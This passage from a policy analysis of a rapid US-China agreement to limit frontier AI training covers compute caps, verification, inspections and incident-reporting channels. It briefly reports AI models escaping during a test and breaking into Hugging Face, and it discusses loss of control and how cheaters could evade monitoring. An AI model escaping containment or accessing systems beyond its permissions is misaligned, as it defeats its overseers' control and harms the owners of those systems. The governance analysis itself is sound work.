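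The paper also describes a slower political route to the full agreement. The two presidents would first promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, banks or hospitals. Their officials would then open secure channels, exchange confidential reports each year and warn each other before large training runs. The two countries would accept limits only after testing their methods of checking compliance. As of December 2026, they have agreed to set up a channel but have not made the promise about cyberattacks. After a shock, they might have to skip most of these steps.

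Part of the draft may already be out of date. The draft focuses on training because, in August 2025, existing models did not seem capable of doing much of the research that leads to superintelligence. Just over a year later, according to Wagman, Amodei was pointing to accelerating AI-assisted development as a reason to slow down. If running today's models is itself dangerous, an agreement would also have to control how companies use them. Scher and colleagues accept that this would be more invasive, and cite that as a reason not to wait.

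### Objections and replies

MIRI's *Summary* acknowledges that governments lack the political will for such an agreement. It notes that this is often true of a policy "right up until it suddenly isn't", and suggests that a crisis, a near miss or public pressure could change it.

Even if the United States and China agreed, other countries might refuse to join. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else did. They propose offering members supervised access to AI chips, denying chips to everyone else, and sanctioning countries that still hold out. That could work on countries that import their chips. Taiwan, which makes most AI chips, is a special case because China does not accept it as a state. Scher and colleagues point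 out that Taiwan, though not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, admits nuclear inspectors under an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA.

Outsiders matter much less to a short agreement. If they would take a couple of years to catch up, as estimated, a one-year limit would expire first.

Another objection is that better algorithms will erode any compute threshold. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed a ban above 10²⁴ FLOP, and Scher and colleagues chose the same number two years later. If algorithms improve by a factor of three each year, as Scher and colleagues estimate, a model at that limit in 2025 could match one that would have needed 3² = 9 times as much computation in 2023, so the same cap would be much looser.

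Miotti proposed that governments meet at least once a year to review the threshold. Scher and colleagues think governments must restrict the research itself, because progress sometimes comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, may have cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven. They call restrictions on research "controversial and normally a bad idea" but see no other way to make a long halt work. They may be right about a halt that lasts decades, but in a rapid agreement a research ban would cause more trouble than it prevented. The leading companies employ roughly 5,000 researchers, and officials would have to tell them which ideas they could no longer work on. The closest precedent Scher and colleagues cite is government restriction of privately produced nuclear research, and American courts have never settled whether that is legal.

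The enforcement terms are the most alarming part. Article XII allows a party with "credible evidence" that someone is developing superintelligence to sabotage or bomb the facilities, even in a country that never joined. The other parties agree not to retaliate, but a country that never joined has made no such promise and could treat the strike as an act of war. If that country had nuclear weapons, the strike might lead to nuclear war.

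Scher and colleagues reply that force is a last resort and that states already attack programmes they fear, as Israel and the United States did in Iran in June 2025. They think clear terms would deter violations and make abuse less likely. An attacker would have to publish its reasons, avoid harming civilians where practical, take no territory and stop once the danger had passed. The council would then review the attack, but it decides by consensus, so it could not condemn the United States or China without that country's consent. They acknowledge that an agreement could leave all this unstated, as similar agreements often do. That seems wiser for a text written quickly, since a dispute over bombing could prevent agreement on everything else.

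Critics also worry that governments would abuse the power to monitor data centres and track researchers. The authors concede some risk but think the present course is worse, because it could leave a handful of people in control of a superintelligence. This reply will persuade only those who expect superintelligence fairly soon.

### Do the details have to come first?

People who want a treaty disagree about how much of it must be drafted before governments start negotiating. Some think a shared goal is enough. They see the demand for technical detail as an excuse for delay, and doubt that governments will adopt a complete text written by outsiders. Trade negotiators often begin with only a general wish to trade more, and find out during the talks what each side will give up. Nuclear powers broadly agreed on avoiding nuclear war, and dealt with testing, the spread of weapons and the size of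 arsenals in separate treaties over decades. In the pandemic talks, by contrast, governments agreed to write a treaty before they agreed on its purpose.

Scher and colleagues think measures must be ready for rapid adoption by the time leaders want to act. Early nuclear diplomacy supports this view. In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union both proposed to abolish nuclear weapons, but the Americans wanted international control in place before they gave up their bombs, and the Soviets wanted a ban on the bombs first. The two countries did not agree to limit the size of their arsenals until 1972.

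A shared goal is probably enough to start negotiations, and perhaps to finish them eventually. To finish within a year, negotiators also need a text, as they had in all the fast cases. The text can be short, since a temporary cap needs only a number, a definition of a training run, a list of who is covered, and start and end dates. Even the MIRI draft isn't ready to sign, because it leaves the precise definition of an AI chip to an unwritten annex.

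### What haste can get wrong

Governments in a hurry may restrict the wrong thing, for example by capping training when the danger comes from stolen weights. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face escaped during a test, so better isolation would have addressed the problem more directly than a training cap. Negotiators are less likely to make this mistake if they ask whether their rule would have prevented the event that alarmed them, or would prevent a worse version of it.

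A hurried agreement may also set a threshold that soon becomes obsolete. In the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. The United States or China could therefore keep an outdated cap in place by refusing to approve a change. It might work better for the cap to fall to a third of its level each year unless both governments agreed to keep it higher, which would roughly offset estimated algorithmic progress. That estimate is uncertain, so the governments would still need to review it.

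The fastest way to write rules is to leave most countries out, and the MIRI drafts show the drawbacks. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version published online alongside Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gave every party a vote in an annual conference. Its council had fifteen members, ten of them elected, and made most decisions by majority. If the agency didn't respond within thirty days to a request for a medium-sized training run, the developer could normally go ahead.

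The November 2025 version replaced all of this with the council of two. A university in Canada would need permission from both an American and a Chinese inspector to train a medium-sized model, and Canada would have no vote on the rules. The countries that called for control of frontier AI in September 2026 are the natural supporters of an agreement, but they might well reject one on these terms.

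A rapid agreement could avoid many of these problems by attempting less. The United States and China could stop their own largest training runs, tell each other where their largest data centres are, and promise to negotiate anything broader with other countries. The agreement could leave out research bans, the use of force and limits on small clusters. If the limit on training applied only to the two countries that wrote it, others would have less reason to object.

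### How should the limits end?

Any temporary limit needs terms for ending it, but most work on AI treaties has paid little attention to them. Finke surveyed arms control and environmental agreements, including the 1922 treaty that limited warships, the main nuclear treaties, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Paris Agreement. None specifies what states would have to achieve for the whole treaty to end. They mostly explain how an individual country can leave.

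Several arms control treaties let a country withdraw if "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk. The United States used such a clause in 2002 to leave a treaty limiting missile defences. North Korea used a similar clause to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, but many other parties still don't recognise its withdrawal.

Finke judges possible conditions for loosening an AI limit by four criteria. The most important is accuracy, which means that the condition reflects the real danger even when companies are trying hard to meet it on paper. The others, in order, are how much sovereignty the condition leaves to each state, whether everyone can tell when it has been met, and whether earlier treaties have used it successfully.

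| Condition for loosening the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
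| A new body sets the conditions later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

Progress in safety is the most accurate condition for ending the agreement, but it is hard to define. In one experiment that Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful content, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the challenge was open to anyone, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If a treaty had used the first test as its condition, governments would have lifted the limit too soon.

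If the limit were set to end after a period without incidents, someone who wanted to keep it could cause an incident on purpose. An incident-free period under the limit would also be weak evidence that more powerful systems were safe.

Finke therefore recommends a fixed period of five years, during which a new international organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limit. These would cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption, and the parties would have to approve them. If the parties couldn't agree by the end of the five years, they could extend the agreement for two more or let it end. The proposal is modelled on the 1985 framework convention on the ozone layer, under which states committed to research before they accepted specific limits. Because AI develops much faster than ozone loss, Finke would apply the limit from the start and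 postpone only the conditions for relaxing it.

If algorithms kept becoming three times as efficient each year, then after five years developers could use a given amount of computation to match a model that would have needed 3⁵ = 243 times as much at the start. A five-year agreement would therefore have to lower its compute cap regularly to keep the cap's original effect.

A party could also leave early, after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement that has just obtained enough chips to train a model at the limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. The members would want to be free of the limit before the data centre was finished. The fastest such build so far took about four months, so a longer notice period might leave them bound while the outsider caught up. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a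 realistic chance of catching up.

A four-month notice period is fairly short, at the 28th percentile in a sample of 86 international agreements. It would suit a government worried about an outsider, but it would give the other members little time to react if the country leaving was the threat.

The MIRI draft takes almost the opposite approach. Before withdrawing, a country must give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. After leaving, it could still face an attack under Article XII if it tried to build superintelligence. These terms would discourage a country from leaving, but also from joining, especially if its leaders had only a few weeks to decide.

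If the parties can't agree, Finke's draft agreement would end, while MIRI's would continue. Finke's rule is probably better for an agreement made in a hurry, because leaders can sign sooner if they know a mistake will expire. But companies can prepare for a known end date by storing up chips and plans. Finke would prefer to raise the cap in steps, so that companies would have no single day on which to resume the race.

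## Could compliance be checked soon enough?

Governments could check a high cap on AI training fairly well within weeks, but a low cap or a ban on research would take much longer. From the first day of an agreement, the United States and China could watch each other's largest data centres by satellite and compare chip sales records with what each side had declared. They would need inspectors inside the buildings to learn what the chips were running, and arranging those inspections would probably take months. Equipment that could check this without exposing company secrets is probably years away.

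### Chips, programs and people

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that the declared uses of AI chips follow the rules, and that no chips are being used in undeclared ways. A government could give a false account of a declared training run, or it could hide undeclared work by running a secret job in a known data centre or building a secret one. A government that cheats will choose the method least likely to be detected, so inspectors gain little by perfecting one check while another stays weak.

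A ban on some kinds of research would be even harder to check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that researchers developed about half of the algorithmic improvements in the Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 models with less computing power than that of eight H100 chips. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so researchers would eventually need to test them on larger clusters, which would be easier to find.

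AI is harder to inspect than missiles. An inspector can measure a missile, and any trained expert can repeat the measurement. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that AI has no equivalent measurement. From outside, a data centre training a banned model looks much like one answering customers' questions. A model's weights fit on a few hard drives, and nothing goes missing when someone copies them. Even with access to the weights, an inspector couldn't reliably determine everything the model might do. Most proposals therefore focus on chips, which are expensive and come from very few factories.

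### Checks that could start at once

Satellites find large data centres much more reliably than small ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the boundary at about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s. A site that size needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a fairly small building. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and none of those below it. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single public study, and intelligence agencies may well do better.

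Electricity records have a similar weakness. AI chips draw a steady load day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. A foreign government would also need the local power company's help to see the records.

Sales records show who bought chips, but not always where the chips are now. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for.

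Whistleblower schemes and interviews can reveal what satellites can't, and they need no new technology. But Baker and colleagues warn that their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Scher suggests copying the American financial regulator, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. A Chinese engineer who exposed a secret state project would still take a terrible risk. Spies can start work without other countries' permission, but their governments may not want to share the evidence.

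How much these gaps matter depends on the compute limit. The MIRI draft bans training above 10²⁴ operations, while two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set the limit at 10²⁷. The table shows how long a hidden site would take to exceed each limit if every H100 performed 10¹⁵ operations a second.

| Hidden site | Could satellites find it? | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
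|---|---|---|---|
| 100 H100s | No | 116 days | 317 years |
| 1,000 H100s | Probably not | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 H100s | Usually, unless the owner disguises it | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 100,000 H100s | Very likely, though a disguise might work | Under 3 hours | 116 days |

A thousand hidden chips could break the MIRI limit in under two weeks, so governments couldn't police it from space. They could police the higher limit of 10²⁷ much more effectively. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) raises the danger that a cheat might link several small sites. But the cheat would still need about 100,000 chips in total to reach 10²⁷ within four months. The higher limit would, however, allow much more capable, and possibly dangerous, models.

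Governments could also choose a limit that is easy to monitor. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a blog post from August 2026, proposes capping the gigawatts of new data centres each country may build. Satellites would show large construction sites within weeks. But such a cap wouldn't restrict how companies used their existing data centres.

### People on site, within months

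Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to check that none are removed. Scher and Thiergart think this could begin immediately if governments allowed access. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates on-site inspection as usable today, though it takes a lot of people and can't provide continuous monitoring.

On-site inspections probably could not begin immediately. Inspectors took 41 days to reach Syria, even though an agency already existed to send them. AI has no such agency, and two rivals would first have to agree on who could enter which rooms. In the meantime, an inspector abroad could watch live video and tell staff where to point the camera. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes this as a relatively established method.

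Counting chips doesn't show what they are used for, so inspectors could also account for the chips' time. The owner would list every job, and the inspectors would check as many as they could and work out whether the unexplained time was enough for a banned training run. A data centre with 100,000 H100s can perform about 8 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. If inspectors could account for 95 percent of those, the remaining 5 percent would be 4 × 10²⁵ operations, which is forty times the MIRI limit but only 4 percent of the higher limit.

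Scher and Thiergart also suggest restricting the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with the rest of the building. They could still run models that answer users' questions, which takes little outside communication, but they couldn't efficiently contribute to a large training run. Inspectors would need to see the hardware, but not the company's code.

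The crudest check is to turn the chips off. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a complete shutdown as a reliable last resort because the operator can cut power to a whole building from one place. A shutdown would also cut off everyone who uses AI services running there, so governments would soon want a less disruptive check.

Auditors inside companies could look for banned research as well as banned training runs. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Scher suggests that an AI system could read all the code and experiment logs at AI companies and report only possible violations, which would protect other secrets. But engineers might trick the system or keep a project out of the files it reads. Auditors would also miss anything at a company they didn't know about.

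### Trusted hardware, within years

Ideally, a device would report whether a company was complying and reveal nothing else. Baker and colleagues describe versions in which the chips would keep secure records of their own work, and others in which separate devices would read the data passing between chips or measure how much power the chips use.

Inspectors could then test a company's account of a training run by repeating part of it. The company would save a copy of the model at regular intervals during training. Inspectors would pick one interval at random, repeat that stretch on computers both sides trusted, and check whether the result matched the copy saved at the end of it. A false account would usually produce a mismatch.

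Some of the technology needed to check compliance exists. Several chipmakers offer or plan a feature called Confidential Computing, which can let two parties run an agreed program on their data without showing it to each other. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted it with Anthropic. But Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could bypass current versions. China would also have good reason to distrust a monitor built into an American chip.

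A simpler mechanism would check only where a chip is. A trusted server would send the chip a signal and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip can't be more than about 1,000 kilometres away. The check would reveal almost nothing about the owner's work. But someone who extracted the chip's secret key could make another device answer in its place.

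In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one kind of secure add-on device in less than two years, and then fit it to existing chips. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that, with serious effort, governments could check compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years. Even perfect devices would miss chips that didn't have them, so the search for hidden sites would have to continue.

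### The case for sending auditors now

In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) argue that the United States and China needn't wait for any of this. They propose "whole-lab inspection", in which each country's inspectors would work inside the other's frontier AI companies. The inspectors could read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, but couldn't change anything. They could also question employees and examine the hardware.

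Much of the information inspectors would need already exists. According to Choussat and Khoja, most AI companies record employees' screens and keystrokes and keep logs of their experiments. Inspectors could sort a company's computing jobs by size and investigate the largest. They could then enforce detailed rules, such as a limit on how long AI agents may work on research without human involvement.

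Choussat and Khoja would accept monitoring that leaks secrets. They argue that the leaks would change little, because employees move between companies, publish research and post breakthroughs on internal chat, and foreign spies can steal much of the rest. They are responding to sceptics who say that governments will refuse such monitoring, and that monitoring that protects secrets isn't yet secure against a determined state, which could fake the chips' workloads or tamper with the chips using lasers.

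The technical half of this argument holds up fairly well for publicly known companies. Scher and Thiergart also concluded that physical access can often make up for missing technology. The argument is weaker for hidden projects. Choussat and Khoja expect chipmakers' records to let both governments count existing chips with confidence, but investigators would still have to find the chips.

The claim about secrets is harder to accept. An inspector with a right to read everything could, at no risk, learn far more than a spy, who has to steal one thing at a time and may get caught. The country in the lead, currently the United States, would lose the most from this.

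Wilkinson and colleagues think neither China nor the United States would agree. They say China "cannot accept" outside access to confidential model weights and training processes, and the United States has no incentive to constrain its AI industry through an international agreement. But they are describing politics before a crisis. Since most Chinese models are already open, China may worry more about exposing unreleased models and training methods.

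### When inspection reveals too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) offers a general explanation for this kind of refusal. It starts from the puzzle that rivals rarely agree to stop an arms race, even though racing is expensive and an agreement should usually leave them better off. Fear of cheating can't fully explain this, because a state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors go anywhere.

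In one model of arms control, a state might build weapons in secret, and its rival can respond, for example by attacking or by building up its own arms. For an agreement to work, inspections must make the first state likely enough to get caught that cheating isn't worth it. They also mustn't reveal so much that the inspecting state would do better to break the agreement and exploit what it had learned. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both requirements.

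A much simplified example with invented numbers shows how this could happen with AI. Suppose China accepts a training cap and the United States checks compliance. China gains 6 points if it cheats undetected and loses 4 if it is caught. If the probability of detection is *p*, cheating is worth 6(1 − *p*) − 4*p* = 6 − 10*p* points on average, so China will comply only if *p* is at least 60 percent.

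Suppose American satellites and spies have a 30 percent chance of detecting Chinese cheating without China's help. Inspections can raise that chance, but every extra 10 percentage points also gives the United States information worth 1 point if it abandons the deal and races ahead. Keeping the deal is worth 2 points to the United States, so China can safely allow inspections only up to a 50 percent chance of detection. That is too low to stop China from cheating, so no agreement is possible, even though both countries would like one.

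| What changes | Detection needed to deter cheating | Most that China can safely allow | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 50% | No |
| Better devices halve what inspectors learn | 60% | 70% | Yes |
| Better satellites provide 45% on their own | 60% | 65% | Yes |
| A shock doubles the value of the deal | 60% | 70% | Yes |
| The shock also doubles the gain from cheating | 75% | 70% | No |
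| The cap is brief, so cheating gains only 1 point | 20% | 50% | Yes, without inspectors |

The last row is encouraging for a temporary limit. If a cheat can't gain much in three months, satellites and spies may be enough.

Coe and Vaynman's historical cases include Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The inspectors wanted to visit Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office responsible for his personal security, and the CIA had reportedly used inspections to contact people plotting against him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Between the world wars, governments agreed to limit battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but not armies or aircraft. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have revealed how few military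 supplies it had.

A weakness of the model is that Coe and Vaynman judge how dangerous inspections were largely by what leaders believed, and after talks have failed it is easy to find leaders who thought the danger too great. Those beliefs can also change. Soviet leaders dropped their objections to missile inspections in the 1980s after deciding that their generals were mostly hiding waste and incompetence. Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), argues that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's summary.

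The missile talks also weaken one of Choussat and Khoja's examples, that American and Russian inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", but it eventually realised it couldn't accept them at its own sites. The 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles relied on narrower inspections, including a sensor at a missile factory that could detect a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. The nearest AI equivalent would be a device that reported only the size of each training run, which is the kind of technology Choussat and Khoja hope to do without.

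Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe applied the theory to AI in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because civilian and military uses look alike and inspectors would have to see sensitive material to tell them apart. They argue that nuclear inspections worked because a visit to a power plant revealed little about a country's armed forces. They propose that leading states and companies agree to mark military AI systems, for example with digital watermarks or separate hardware, so that others can recognise them. This would replace attempts to control AI itself.

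That seems too pessimistic about a training cap. If the cap covers every large run, inspectors don't need to know which ones are military. Coe and Vaynman mention that governments in the 1930s could similarly have banned all motor vehicles, so that inspectors wouldn't have to tell trucks from military transport, but at an enormous cost to the economy. A training cap would cost much less, but it would have to include military data centres, where both governments would least want inspectors.

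The danger also depends on the type of inspection. Counting chips reveals little about how a company trains its models, while reading its code reveals a great deal. The United States and China could probably accept chip counts long before code inspections.

### The first 90 days

Suppose the two governments sign the 90-day limit described earlier, and inspectors arrive in the sixth week, as they did in Syria. The table gives a rough judgement of what each government could know about the other by the end of the 90 days.

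| Question | Likely answer by day 90 |
|---|---|
| Is it still building large data centres? | Clear, from satellite images |
| How many chips are in its biggest declared sites? | A fairly good count, if inspectors can enter |
| Are its known companies training above the cap? | Fairly clear if inspectors can read the job records or the chips are off. Otherwise uncertain |
| Does it have a hidden site with 100,000 chips? | Probably not, but without certainty |
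| Does it have a hidden site with 10,000 chips or fewer? | Nobody could rule it out |
| Are its researchers developing better algorithms? | Largely unknown |

A hidden site with 10,000 H100s could perform about 8 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. That is less than a tenth of a 10²⁷ cap, so the two governments could reasonably sign a brief limit at that level before any inspectors were ready. But it is nearly eighty times the MIRI limit, so they couldn't enforce that limit with much confidence in that time.

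Governments would also have to interpret unclear evidence quickly. Baker and colleagues suggest that a suspicious government should first ask for an explanation, then investigate further, and then demand that the other side pause the chips in question. Each step would take days. If China turned inspectors away from a building, US officials might assume it was hiding a training run when it was hiding smuggled chips or a military project, much as their predecessors misread Iraq.

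The arithmetic assumes that a cheating government trains a new model from scratch. A government could instead secretly copy a nearly finished model, saved when the limit began, to a hidden site and finish training it there with far fewer chips. Inspectors would have no way to prove that nobody had made a copy.

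## What can be prepared before the next shock?

Before a shock, governments can write an agreement, draft the orders that would carry it out and train inspectors. This preparation shortens the time between a government's decision to accept a limit and the day the limit becomes binding, but it does much less to bring about that decision.

| Delay after a shock | Can preparation shorten it? |
|---|---|
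| Working out what happened | Partly. Good records and reporting duties help, but a thief or a foreign intelligence service won't file a report |
| Writing the text | Yes, from months to days, if governments have already settled the main terms |
| Getting legal power over companies | Yes, if legislatures first pass a standby law that takes effect in an emergency |
| Sending inspectors | Partly. Governments can recruit and train them, but the other side still has to let them in |
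| Building monitoring devices that both sides trust | Yes, but the work has to start years ahead |
| Persuading leaders to limit their own companies | Very little |

The draft test ban treaty of August 1962 sped up the talks in Moscow, but only eleven months later, once the Soviet Union wanted a deal.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, call the legal, technical and institutional means of stopping AI development an "Off Switch". They want governments to build it now and eventually use it. They think even people who doubt that AI could escape control should support building it, because it would also help against terrorism and instability between states. This is reasonable, but governments that expect pressure to use the switch have a reason not to build it.

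### Chatham House's plan as a procedure

Wilkinson and colleagues start with an off-the-shelf agreement that governments can adopt quickly in a crisis. States would settle the core in advance, including its scope, the main duties, the technical terms and an outline of how to deal with cheating. The rest would be modules, and negotiators could choose the ones that fit the crisis. Existing bodies would enforce the agreement where possible.

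Supporters of drafting treaty text before a crisis argue that diplomats could do it calmly, because agreeing on wording doesn't oblige anyone to adopt it. They could leave the hard questions about enforcement, costs and sovereignty for later. This is probably the weakest part of the plan, since those questions are what delay treaties. The pandemic negotiators postponed their hard questions and still have no agreement in force. A draft that leaves these questions out might save only the weeks needed to agree on the easier provisions.

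Governments would also agree on triggers. Evidence that someone had used AI to design a biological weapon, for example, could automatically start an exchange of threat reports. At home, a trigger would activate emergency powers to demand data from companies and temporarily restrict what they operate. Wilkinson and colleagues want courts and legislatures to supervise these powers.

Wilkinson and colleagues propose giving AI security institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, formal duties in a crisis. The institutes now mostly advise and do research. Under the proposal, their staff would work more closely with senior politicians and join rapid-response teams that cross borders, as medical teams do in an outbreak. The teams would start among allies who already share intelligence, which is practical but leaves out China.

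Experts and diplomats would stay in private contact with their counterparts abroad. Companies would set up emergency contacts with governments and build ways to shut their models down.

Suppose all this existed when thieves used a stolen model to shut down hospitals in three countries. The developer might recognise its model in the attack records and tell its national institute that night. The institute's finding would set off the trigger, and the government would order cloud companies to cut off any copies they were hosting. Institutes in the three countries would compare evidence and publish a joint account of the cause. Diplomats would separate the module on stolen weights from the draft and offer it for signature.

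Governments would probably leave the module on training limits where it was, because the procedure only helps them do what the incident already makes them want to do.

Some organisations could prepare without waiting for states to agree. The Financial Stability Board could extend its crisis arrangements to AI failures in financial markets, and the UN's technology office could write a protocol for incidents that cross borders.

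Wilkinson and colleagues call the approach second-best and accept that governments will use a draft only if they want to at the time. They also say that globally agreed, binding action to stop autonomous systems from escalating a crisis is "decades away at best", which is hard to reconcile with their hope for rapid binding rules.

### Was Kigali fast or only patient?

Wilkinson and colleagues' main example of a ready draft is the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol. It phases down hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), gases that replaced CFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners. Governments wanted to limit HFCs because they trap heat, and HFCs do very little harm to ozone. Wilkinson and colleagues say an American-led draft was ready years before governments were and led to faster agreement, but they mistakenly describe that agreement as being about protecting the ozone layer.

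Micronesia and Mauritius proposed an amendment in 2009, as did the United States, Canada and Mexico later that year. In November 2015, after years of resistance from India and others, governments agreed to work towards an amendment in 2016. They adopted one in Kigali, Rwanda, on 15 October 2016, and it entered into force on 1 January 2019. The United States ratified it in 2022.

The amendment took eleven months from the decision to negotiate seriously, or seven years from the first proposal. The early drafts probably helped during those eleven months, but the negotiators still had to bargain over when each country would make cuts. The final text gave India and several other countries until 2028 to freeze their use, four years later than China.

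The Kigali Amendment is mainly an example of patient negotiation. No disaster prompted it, so it isn't evidence of how quickly a draft can become law after a shock. Its negotiators also had advantages that AI negotiators lack, including a treaty already in force, a fund to help poorer countries pay, and substitutes that companies could sell.

Kigali does support one part of the plan. Alongside the formal sessions, delegates held informal talks where they could try out ideas without committing their governments. American and Chinese officials could discuss a draft on AI in the same way, even if neither government was ready to endorse it.

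### How a US-China incident channel could work

The U.S. and Chinese presidents agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, but neither government has published a design. Elmgren and Koh had proposed one after the Beijing summit in May, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*.

The existing hotlines between Washington and Beijing would be inadequate in an AI crisis, according to War on the Rocks. The two governments announced a secure telephone link between their presidents in 1998, but calls on it went unanswered after American aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after two military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. A separate defence line needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call. Neither line has specialists who could explain what an AI system was doing and whether it mattered.

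Elmgren and Koh would have civilian agencies run the new channel. The US State Department could run the American side with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already deals with the main developers. China's foreign ministry could work with the country's internet regulator. Notices would be voluntary and limited to technical facts, and officials would argue about blame elsewhere. Regular exchanges in quiet periods would keep the channel working.

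A voluntary line is easier to agree on because, if both sides expect to benefit, neither can withhold it to win concessions. It would not be a control, or even oblige either side to give notice.

The hardest question is what counts as an incident. Elmgren and Koh define it as a sudden event in which an AI system endangers life or property and an urgent, large-scale response is needed. That definition would probably exclude the Hugging Face breach, which did limited damage, although the next escape might be worse. Governments should include such near misses, even if that means more false alarms.

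A reported near miss from the spring of 2026 would be harder to classify. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), citing CNN, says an American military analyst used a chatbot to assess a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear weapons parts bound for Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces were assembling when a senior analyst noticed the mistake. The Pentagon declined to comment.

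A civilian office probably wouldn't have known about that operation, and the Pentagon would have been unlikely to disclose it voluntarily. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, proposes adapting existing defence channels for such cases. It also proposes a standing dialogue in which the two sides agree on definitions, exchange information routinely and review incidents afterwards.

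Neither government can pass on what its companies haven't told it. In July 2025 only China and the EU required developers of general-purpose AI to report incidents, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Companies that sign the EU's code of practice have 2 to 15 days to report an incident, depending on its severity, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). They must then send updates every four weeks. Under Chinese rules, providers must "promptly" inform the authorities about illegal content or misuse, the Future of Life Institute notes.

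California and New York have since passed incident-reporting laws. New York allows about 72 hours to report, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*. But the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, says neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face breach.

The table adapts Elmgren and Koh's design. The deadlines and the inclusion of near misses are additions to it.

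| Question | A workable answer |
|---|---|
| What must each side report? | Loss of control, serious malfunctions, stolen weights and misuse by criminals or terrorists, including near misses that could happen again on a larger scale |
| Who sends the notice? | One civilian office in each government, using what companies tell it |
| How soon? | A short notice within 24 hours of a credible suspicion, and fuller facts within 72 hours |
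| Who answers? | An engineer who can judge the facts and a diplomat who can reach a minister, both on duty day and night |
| What happens between incidents? | Monthly test messages and regular drills |

The 24 hours should start when someone has a credible suspicion, because confirming it could take weeks, as it did at OpenAI. Companies would also need to train the people who monitor alerts to recognise suspicious ones.

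A political crisis could still shut down the channel. China suspended military, police and climate talks with the United States after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022, according to ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*. The climate talks were civilian, so having civilians run the AI channel offers only limited protection. Asia Society warns that without capable agencies behind it, "leader-level endorsement produces a channel rather than a process".

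### Planning for failure

AI companies' safety policies mostly describe how to prevent disasters. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that they largely neglect what happens when prevention fails. Even very good safeguards will probably fail eventually. If safeguards had an independent 99 percent chance of stopping each of 100 serious incidents, the chance that at least one got through would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent.

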